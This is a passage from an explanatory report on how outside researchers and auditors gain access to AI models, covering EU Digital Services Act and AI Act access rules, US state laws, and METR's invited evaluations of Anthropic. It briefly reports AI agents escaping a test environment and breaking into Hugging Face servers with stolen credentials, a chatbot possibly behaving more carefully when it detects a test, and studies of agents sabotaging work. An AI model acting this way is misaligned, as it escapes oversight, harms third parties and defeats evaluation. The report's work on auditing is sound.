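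At least one leak followed from research access. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the model's weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A remote interface would probably have prevented this, because the researchers would never have held the weights.

**On-site testing.** Auditors can work at the company's offices on company-controlled machines. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider on-site testing the most secure option but hard to arrange across borders, because governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. It also requires travel and staff to supervise the auditors. Auditors could still remember what they learned and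 carry it to a competitor they test next, although employees who change jobs pose a similar risk.

A remote interface costs less to use and can let auditors run many white-box tests while the weights stay on the company's servers. But the results can reveal more than intended. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from its token probabilities alone. One alternative is for auditors to develop their tests on a mock model before the tests are run on the real one.

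Secure enclaves are protected areas of a computer's hardware whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. In principle, they could let an auditor test a model without her seeing the company's weights or the company seeing her tests. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical way to protect the data going into a test, but said it was unknown whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still had to be online at the same time. An enclave also doesn't stop an auditor from inferring secrets from the results. It doesn't by itself prove that the company loaded the model its customers use, though a digital fingerprint of the file can help with that.

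Another method, homomorphic encryption, allows calculations on data that stay encrypted throughout. Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for large language models.

Confidentiality agreements are cheap, and financial auditors sign them routinely. Penalties for breaching them give people a reason to be careful. But a contract can't retrieve weights once they are on the internet, and it does little against a foreign intelligence service that breaks into an auditor's laptop. A confidentiality agreement may also prevent an auditor from publishing what she found. Tlaie and Farrell warn that such agreements shouldn't weaken protections for whistleblowers.

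Hurel and colleagues recommend combining these measures with ordinary security, such as logins that expire, records of each session, and access limited to what a particular test requires. They also suggest liability waivers or safe harbors for good-faith researchers. When they published in May 2026, no shared international standard existed for any of this, so each company and evaluator had to negotiate terms.

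Security is therefore a stronger reason to control deep access carefully than to refuse it altogether. But nearly all these arrangements require the company's agreement. An independent auditor who accepts one becomes an invited evaluator, and an auditor the company doesn't invite can use only an ordinary account or an open model.

### What the housing researcher's prompts can't show

The housing researcher doesn't need deeper access to answer her main question. If her matched prompts reveal a difference, the company can't refute it by pointing out that she hasn't seen the weights.

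She couldn't establish why it happened. The model might have learned the pattern from its training data, or the developer's hidden instructions might have encouraged it. Access to activations could help her test whether the model was inferring ethnicity from names. The company's internal test reports might show that staff knew about the problem before release.

If she found no difference, she could conclude less. The chatbot might have detected that thousands of nearly identical questions were a test and given more careful answers than a real tenant would get. It might also show bias only in longer conversations, or in a language she hadn't tried.

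The auditor also couldn't determine how many tenants had received biased advice. Even with access to the model's weights, she would need other users' private conversations to find out.

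## Laws that give outsiders a right of access

A safe harbor only protects researchers from punishment, so it would not get the housing researcher those conversations. To see what the company keeps private, she needs either its permission or a law that requires it to grant access.

Most laws that give outsiders a right of access give it to a regulator. In October 2026 TikTok, X and Meta lost a High Court challenge to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which had demanded large amounts of data about how they moderate harmful content. Hudson (2026), in *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*, reports that this was the first legal test of Ofcom's power to request data under the Online Safety Act. British academics gain little directly from that power, because Ofcom chooses the questions and decides how much to publish.

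Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right of access to platform data, and it goes further than any other law discussed here. The researchers choose their own questions, and the platform neither picks nor pays them. The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly audit by auditors they hire, and to show those auditors the data they need.

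### How a researcher gets internal data

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify. Each service also answers to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, in the country where it has its European base, which for most big American companies is Ireland.

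Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a researcher who wants internal data to apply to the coordinator, not the platform. She must belong to a research organization, which in EU law means a university or another body that mainly does research and does not do it for profit. She must be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can keep the data secure, and explain why she needs it. She must also promise to publish her results free of charge.

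A researcher's project must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or assess what the platform does about them. According to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, these risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. The definition is broad enough to cover most studies of discrimination, but studies of risks outside the EU don't qualify. The researcher can live anywhere, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

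If the coordinator accepts the application, it gives the applicant "vetted researcher" status for that one project and orders the platform to provide the data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets most of the timetable.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to order access | Coordinator | 80 working days, longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for changes to the order | Platform | 15 days |
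| Rule on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
| Finish the mediation | Coordinator and platform | 40 working days |

If every step took the maximum time allowed, the researcher would wait nearly eight months before the platform had to hand anything over. Mediation is voluntary for the coordinator and the platform pays for it, so most cases should take less time.

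A platform can object to an order only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that providing them would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. In either case it has to propose another way to meet the researcher's purpose. The Commission added that commercial considerations are not an automatic reason to refuse, though they may justify stricter conditions, such as making the researcher work in a secure computing environment from which she can't remove the data. A platform that thinks the researcher should not have qualified may have to go to court. In Ireland this means an appeal under broadcasting law, with short deadlines, according to Mondaq.

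The Commission's examples of what a researcher could request include records of what individual users saw, data on how a platform targets ads, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a feature on different users. Outsiders could not collect most of this by scraping. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but researchers can also request data that a catalogue omits. Platforms can't restrict which analysis software a researcher uses unless the coordinator's order says so.

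A coordinator can attach a non-disclosure agreement to the data. But the researcher has a duty to publish her results, so a platform would find it hard to use such an agreement to suppress them.

### Public data without a regulator's approval

A separate paragraph of Article 40 covers data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts and the number of times people shared them. Platforms must give researchers access to this data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Researchers still have to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study systemic risks in the EU. But they don't need to be affiliated with a research organization, so someone at a civil-rights group can qualify.

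No coordinator vets these requests. This saves months, but it means the platform first decides whether an applicant meets the conditions, and each platform has designed its own form. Bruns, a media scholar, notes that some platforms ask for much more information than Article 40 requires. Among the applications that researchers and platforms have reported, X rejected about three quarters of those it received, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

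### Almost a year without an approval

The rules on internal data took effect on October 29, 2025, as Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported, three years after the EU passed the Act. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, filed one of the first requests that week. It asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the results.

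Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and some covered AI features. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access.

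In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in Hamburg that coordinators still had not approved any applications, according to notes by Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. The rules had taken effect more than ten months earlier. Coordinators normally have 80 working days, or about four months, to decide, but they can take longer if they explain the delay. Weller said they went through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval.

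She listed other practical problems. Researchers who want to compare platforms have to apply separately for each one. They have to guess what data a company holds, because the catalogues are still superficial. They also need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment, and security that meets international standards. A small non-profit may not have the staff that a large university has to help with this.

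It is too early to call the scheme a failure on this evidence, because the coordinators were handling their first applications and later ones should be faster. But a researcher who wanted internal data about the 2025 or 2026 elections in Europe could not get it this way in time to inform voters.

### The cases against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission has done more to enforce the rule on public data. On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. Two of the three breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its unreliable archive of ads. For the third, the Commission found that X's terms barred researchers from scraping or otherwise independently collecting public data, and that its official application process created further obstacles, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.

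In California, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for breaking a ban on scraping, and the non-profit won mainly because X had no losses it could recover. In the EU, the Commission treated the same kind of ban as a breach of the researchers' rights. Article 40 therefore also gives some protection against such bans, at least to people who meet its conditions and collect only public data.

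X had 90 working days to fix problems with its ad archive and researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so X could face a much larger penalty if it doesn't comply.

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also made it too hard for researchers to get public data, and that the data researchers did get were often incomplete or unreliable. The companies can respond before any final decision. TikTok's high approval rate does not refute the findings against it, because approved researchers can still receive poor data.

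Meta has since settled another part of its case. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes binding promises Meta made on November 30, 2026, about how users report illegal posts and challenge its moderation decisions. The complaint about researchers therefore appears to remain open, more than a year after the preliminary findings.

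Researchers depend on the Commission for this because they may have no remedy of their own. Peers notes that the EU's courts have not yet decided whether private individuals can sue a platform for breaking the Act.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines, the first AI chatbot on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The extra duties apply four months after the Commission notifies a company, so OpenAI's begin in January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). As of early December 2026, no chatbot developer has to answer a request under Article 40 yet, though Google already does for the AI summaries in its search engine.

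The Act has no category for chatbots. ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web and its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the decision covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves web pages but not the part that converses. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say the decision doesn't appear to separate the two, and that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. They point out, however, that the Commission listed Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages.

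This dispute determines how much the housing researcher would gain. From January she could ask for a sample of the housing advice that ChatGPT gave to Europeans, with enough detail to compare how it treated people of different backgrounds. Discrimination is one of the risks the Act covers, and her university post should satisfy the affiliation rule. She would have to study tenants in a European city such as Lyon instead of Chicago. If a tenant asked ChatGPT to search for flats, she could probably get access to the conversation. If he only asked which neighborhoods would suit him and the model answered without searching the web, OpenAI could argue that the conversation did not involve the search engine.

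The rule on public data would help a researcher studying a chatbot less than it helps those who study social media, because users' conversations with a chatbot are not public. She would also be able to search the ad archive that the Act requires, which has become relevant because OpenAI now sells advertising inside ChatGPT in Europe.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers data about how people have used a service. It doesn't clearly entitle them to run new tests on a version of the model without safeguards, or to inspect its weights. Regulators have a wider right, since they can require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms.

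### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates models directly and gives the Commission the right of access to them. If the Commission lacks the information to judge whether a developer is complying, or wants to investigate systemic risks, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, along with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

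An outside expert could examine a frontier model against the developer's wishes only if the Commission chose her, and researchers have no right to apply. A researcher who was not chosen could send her findings to the scientific panel that advises the Commission and hope that the panel acts on them. The panel can issue a formal alert about a dangerous model.

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, but leaves open whether outsiders take part. Companies that sign the 2025 Code of Practice, however, agree to have both their own staff and qualified outsiders evaluate a new model before release. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked for suitable evaluators and found none. After release, they agree to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought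 and a version with few safeguards.

The code's ban on retaliation applies as part of this arrangement, so researchers who were rejected by the company or never applied can't count on it. But the company must publish its criteria for free access, which gives a rejected applicant better grounds for complaint than a private refusal would.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the report must cover third-party evaluations. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

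*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the thinking behind California's SB 53. Frontier companies have most of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies get powers to check their claims. The report calls SB 53 a first step and says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

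This gives outside researchers documents they can use to compare a company's published plan with what its models do. Anyone can report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and the law protects certain employees who warn about dangers. But it doesn't require a company to give outside testers access or prevent it from banning them, and it deals with catastrophes, not harms like biased housing advice.

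Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Like California's law, the act will let uninvited researchers read more but won't give them a right to test anything.

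In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill, SB 315, that differs from the California and New York laws mainly by requiring independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Companies would have to give an auditor access, but the requirement does not by itself entitle a critic to be that auditor.

### Bills that would require or reward outside assessment

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American proposals of this kind as of September 2026, covering bills, executive actions and industry plans. The center, a civil-liberties group in Washington, uses "third-party assessment" for any arrangement in which outside parties assess, evaluate, audit or verify an AI system. This includes assessments by consultants whom the developer selects and pays, so a law could require third-party assessment of every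 frontier model without giving any independent auditor access.

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a federal framework that would greatly expand the Illinois idea of independent audits for large developers. Its prospects are uncertain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Congress has introduced many AI bills but enacted few.

Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Without licensing, a small non-profit could qualify as an evaluator without going through an expensive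 approval process, but no public body would check whether evaluators were competent or independent. Uninvited researchers would apparently gain nothing, because permission to act as an evaluator is little use to someone no developer wants to engage.

California has considered rewarding companies that volunteer for assessment. SB 813, which the non-profit Fathom backed, would have set up certified panels to test AI models and given some legal protection to companies that took part, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). It did not pass in 2025. In June 2026 its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said he was amending it to fit with AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, so that together they would set standards for third-party assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). The 2025 version of SB 813 would not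 have extended that legal protection to a researcher who later found a fault the panel had missed, and it might have made it harder for people harmed by the fault to sue.

The Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment but warns that tests that measure what assessors want to measure are still very hard to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. This is a good reason not to treat one official audit as final, and also a reason to let uninvited researchers check the results. None of these proposals clearly allows them to.

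### The American bill that would have opened up platforms

Congress has considered giving researchers a right of access, but only to social media platforms. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which three senators first proposed in December 2021, combined this right with the Knight First Amendment Institute's safe harbor.

Researchers would have sent their proposals to the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of American science. If the agency approved a proposal, the platform would have had to supply the data under privacy and security rules set by the Federal Trade Commission. Platforms would also have had to publish some information, such as details of their ads. Like Article 40, the design put a public body between the researcher and the company, but it would also have protected people who collected data without the platform's permission.

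Senators introduced the bill in 2022 and again in 2023, but neither version became law. If either had passed, the New York University researchers whom Facebook banned in 2021 could have asked for the ad data through the government.

### Privacy, trade secrets and compelled speech

Platforms opposed Article 40, arguing that their data were too sensitive to entrust to researchers. Weller pointed out that some of the same companies sell such data. The worry has some basis, since in the Cambridge Analytica affair an academic passed on the data of millions of Facebook users. But Facebook had given him access without any regulator checking his plans. Under Article 40, a coordinator examines the researcher's security in advance, can require her to work in a secure environment, and can withdraw her status if she breaks the conditions.

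Those safeguards should be enough for most data about posts and ads. Chatbot conversations are harder to protect. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a conversation can identify its author even after the company removes the name. For many questions, the researcher doesn't need to read the conversations. OpenAI could run her analysis on its own servers and return only totals, although she would have to trust OpenAI to run it correctly.

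Companies also fear that competitors will learn their trade secrets. To protect those secrets, the European rules turn first to changing how researchers see the data, and only then to letting the company withhold it. That seems a fair compromise for a table of ad prices, but it would be less reassuring for the weights of a frontier model, because a leak could not be undone. This may be why the AI Act reserves such deep access for the Commission and its experts.

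The free speech objection arises mainly in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In September 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not force social networks to report how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism and misinformation, because this would make them take positions on contested subjects. A law that required an AI company to explain its model's political views might fail for the same reason.

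Supporters of access laws reply that governments have long required businesses to disclose facts about their products. The Supreme Court accepted such requirements for factual and uncontroversial information in advertising in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Giving a vetted researcher existing records looks more like letting in an inspector than like publishing an opinion, so a right modeled on Article 40 should stand a better chance in court than California's reporting rule did. No American court has had to rule on such a right, because Congress has never enacted one.

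## When the company chooses the evaluator

American law gives outsiders no general right to examine the non-public side of a frontier model, so they usually need the developer's invitation. An invited evaluator can test unreleased models, read internal records and interview staff, which the housing researcher never could. In return, the company has a say in who does the testing, how long they get and what they may publish.

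### How an invitation works

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. On its website, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. An evaluator like METR can suggest a project or turn one down, but it can't start one without the company's consent. It also knows that a company unhappy with one report can refuse another evaluation.

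The two sides then agree on a contract, which can set what the evaluator may see, what it must keep secret, and whether the company may review a draft. These contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to say what a typical one contains. Most of what outsiders know comes from evaluators who describe their own terms.

A consultancy normally charges the company it examines. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its 2026 assessment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. Free usage is a much weaker tie than a fee, but several developers give METR this kind of access and usage, and its research would be harder without that support.

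The time evaluators get varies widely. Outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic the following year studying the company's records.

Companies often keep some control over publication. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read their chains of thought. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside a company could deliberately cause harm, might try to, and would get the chance. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public report.

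### Independent in one respect, dependent in another

An evaluator can be independent of a company in some ways and not others, so it is useful to ask separately who chose the evaluator, who paid, and who decided what the public would see. The two hiring-software companies from the first section, METR, and the invented housing researcher show how the answers can differ.

| | Housing researcher | HireVue's consultancy | pymetrics' auditors | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
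|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Nobody but herself | HireVue | pymetrics | Anthropic agreed to let METR in |
| Who paid | Not the company | HireVue | pymetrics | Not Anthropic, apart from free model usage |
| What the public got | Everything she found | A report behind a non-disclosure agreement | The full audit, with company employees as co-authors | METR's conclusions, without most of the key evidence |

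pymetrics paid for its audit and published all of it. METR took no fee from Anthropic, yet its readers can check less of its work. Knowing who paid is therefore a poor guide to how much of a report outsiders can verify.

An evaluator can also control its methods and conclusions without controlling the evidence. Even an evaluator that is free in all these respects may have no power to make the company fix anything.

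### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR went into Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of AI. Rapid acceleration would leave less time to test each model before the company built the next. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for this acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two.

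METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing power, headcount and how employees used AI. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this "unprecedented access".

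Anthropic still set the terms of METR's access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company could decline individual requests, though it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR learned far more about the company than most outside testers do. But it didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic didn't offer them, so METR relied on Anthropic's own figures for what the newest models could do.

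Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one. Scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure.

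The public figures alone are therefore weak support for "about twice as fast". METR's confidence rested partly on evidence that it could not publish.

### A critical finding

METR also compared Anthropic's August report with the private version. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

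METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". This criticizes how Anthropic presented an uncertain number, and doesn't show that the number was false. Only someone with the private report could make this sort of criticism.

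METR had been more critical of Anthropic earlier in the year. Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) replied that the report's evidence was not enough to establish this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and unsuitable questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because other evidence had since shown that the model couldn't do the work. It published its original review alongside a later version that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and told readers to prefer the original.

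Anthropic told investors in early November that it might soon meet its acceleration threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She read the public version and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further, Mowshowitz notes, and that analysis may be the most important part for anyone worried about acceleration.

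Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But according to Brinsa, he defended them because the removed details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up.

The reason for the redactions is plausible. A study of why one company is improving so quickly could easily help its competitors do the same, and a safety evaluation that sped up the whole industry would defeat much of its purpose. But the same details are worth a great deal of money, and Anthropic alone decided which redactions were necessary. A company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same reason and might remove much the same evidence.

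In 2025, METR saw the full version of a report on whether a Claude model might sabotage Anthropic's work and found Anthropic's redactions "justified on balance" (METR, 2025). In 2026, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for its redactions without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

METR did win permission to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended significantly on hidden evidence. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, which is impossible when a company uses a non-disclosure agreement to keep a whole report secret. But other scientists still can't repeat the analysis or point out mistakes in it.

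Someone else could check the evidence without all of it becoming public. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company and ask for the full report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving unredacted reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Either step would at least put the evidence before people whom Anthropic's management had not picked.

### Whether METR is too close to Anthropic

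In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He named METR as an example, compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. On October 15 the company announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment. Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

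In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small for the job and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from a shared research center, Constellation, which hosts some AI company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rules.

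Many of these ties come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. It has drawn many people into AI safety, and some of its donors have funded the field, so staff at developers and evaluators often have friends and former colleagues in common. Evaluators may go easy on people they know. They may also share developers' views about which risks matter. If both groups fear a catastrophe, they may study that risk thoroughly but overlook other harms, such as biased housing advice.

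METR's two critical reviews are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, since a captured evaluator would be unlikely to tell readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The reviews don't rule out a subtler effect on which questions METR asks or how strongly it words its answers. The problem is also hard to avoid, because few people understand how frontier models are trained, and many of them have worked at the companies or know someone who does.

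Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't remove its supervisors, because the law put them there, but Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game a review. A team that works in the company's offices may notice more, but it still depends on the company for access to information.

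### OpenAI's dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On October 9 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it did not say which information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it needed a high degree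 of trust to do its work.

Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

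Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Bringing in an evaluator doesn't give every employee permission to tell it anything, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while talking to METR for a good reason. A company could also use a broad confidentiality rule to get rid of someone who had been too frank. Both accounts could be partly true, because what Korbak regarded as answering METR's questions may be what OpenAI regards as mishandling.

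The effect on future evaluations may not depend much on who is right. The three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Even if an evaluator has a generous contract, an engineer who has read the news might now check with a lawyer before answering questions, or stick to what is already in the documents. That could limit evaluations like METR's assessment of Anthropic, which drew on interviews for things that charts couldn't show, such as why researchers now tried experiments they would once have skipped.

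The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. Clearer rules would help those monitors. If the contract listed the subjects employees may discuss and barred the company from punishing them for it, both sides would know in advance what counted as a breach.

### Whether companies act on the findings

In November 2026 a team led by Stephen Casper, who had earlier argued against relying on black-box audits, looked for evidence that outside evaluations change what AI companies do. Their paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

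The team identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in these reports. It classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a real safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the team's criteria for a significant risk. The team then searched public sources for what each company had done about them.

For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a particular step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and had credited the finding. Governments had documented some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, but only one case led to binding action.

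The 86% of problems counted as having no response may include some that companies fixed, because a company that fixes a fault quietly, or without naming whoever reported it, counts as not having responded. Companies have reasons to stay quiet, since describing a new safeguard in detail can help people get around it. The study also mixes invited evaluations with work by outsiders who had only an ordinary account, so the overall figure can't show whether an invitation makes a company more likely to act.

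The definition also excludes some real responses to outside findings. After METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report, the company planned to revise it, but a revised report doesn't count because it is neither a new safeguard nor a change to the model.

The result is more damaging as evidence of how little outsiders can verify. A reader who learns that a model failed a test usually cannot find out whether the company fixed the problem. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that formal arrangements for responding to findings, verifying repairs and following up could make AI companies react more consistently. An evaluator cannot do this work if its contract ends on the day it reports.

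### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors published in January 2026, is the most developed plan for making invited evaluation stricter. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep and secure access to non-public information, so the housing researcher's study would not qualify, however good it was.

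An audit of this kind would examine the whole company as well as the model. Auditors would look at how people might misuse a system, how it might misbehave by accident, whether someone could steal the model or its users' data, and whether it could cause wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would interview staff and inspect records of decisions. They would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held.

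The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much a reader can conclude from an audit. They differ from the access levels discussed earlier, which describe what an evaluator can see.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, in which the auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The paper describes it as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on the company's word, and assess risks across the company. The paper calls for the leading developers to reach that level soon.

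AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take even less for granted. At AAL-4, they would check the company continuously and could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. According to the paper, neither level is technically or organizationally feasible yet.

METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its interviews and use of company-wide data resemble AAL-2, but METR studied one question, did not test the unreleased models, and had to accept that Anthropic could refuse requests. The assessment therefore falls well short of ruling out deception, and METR never claimed otherwise.

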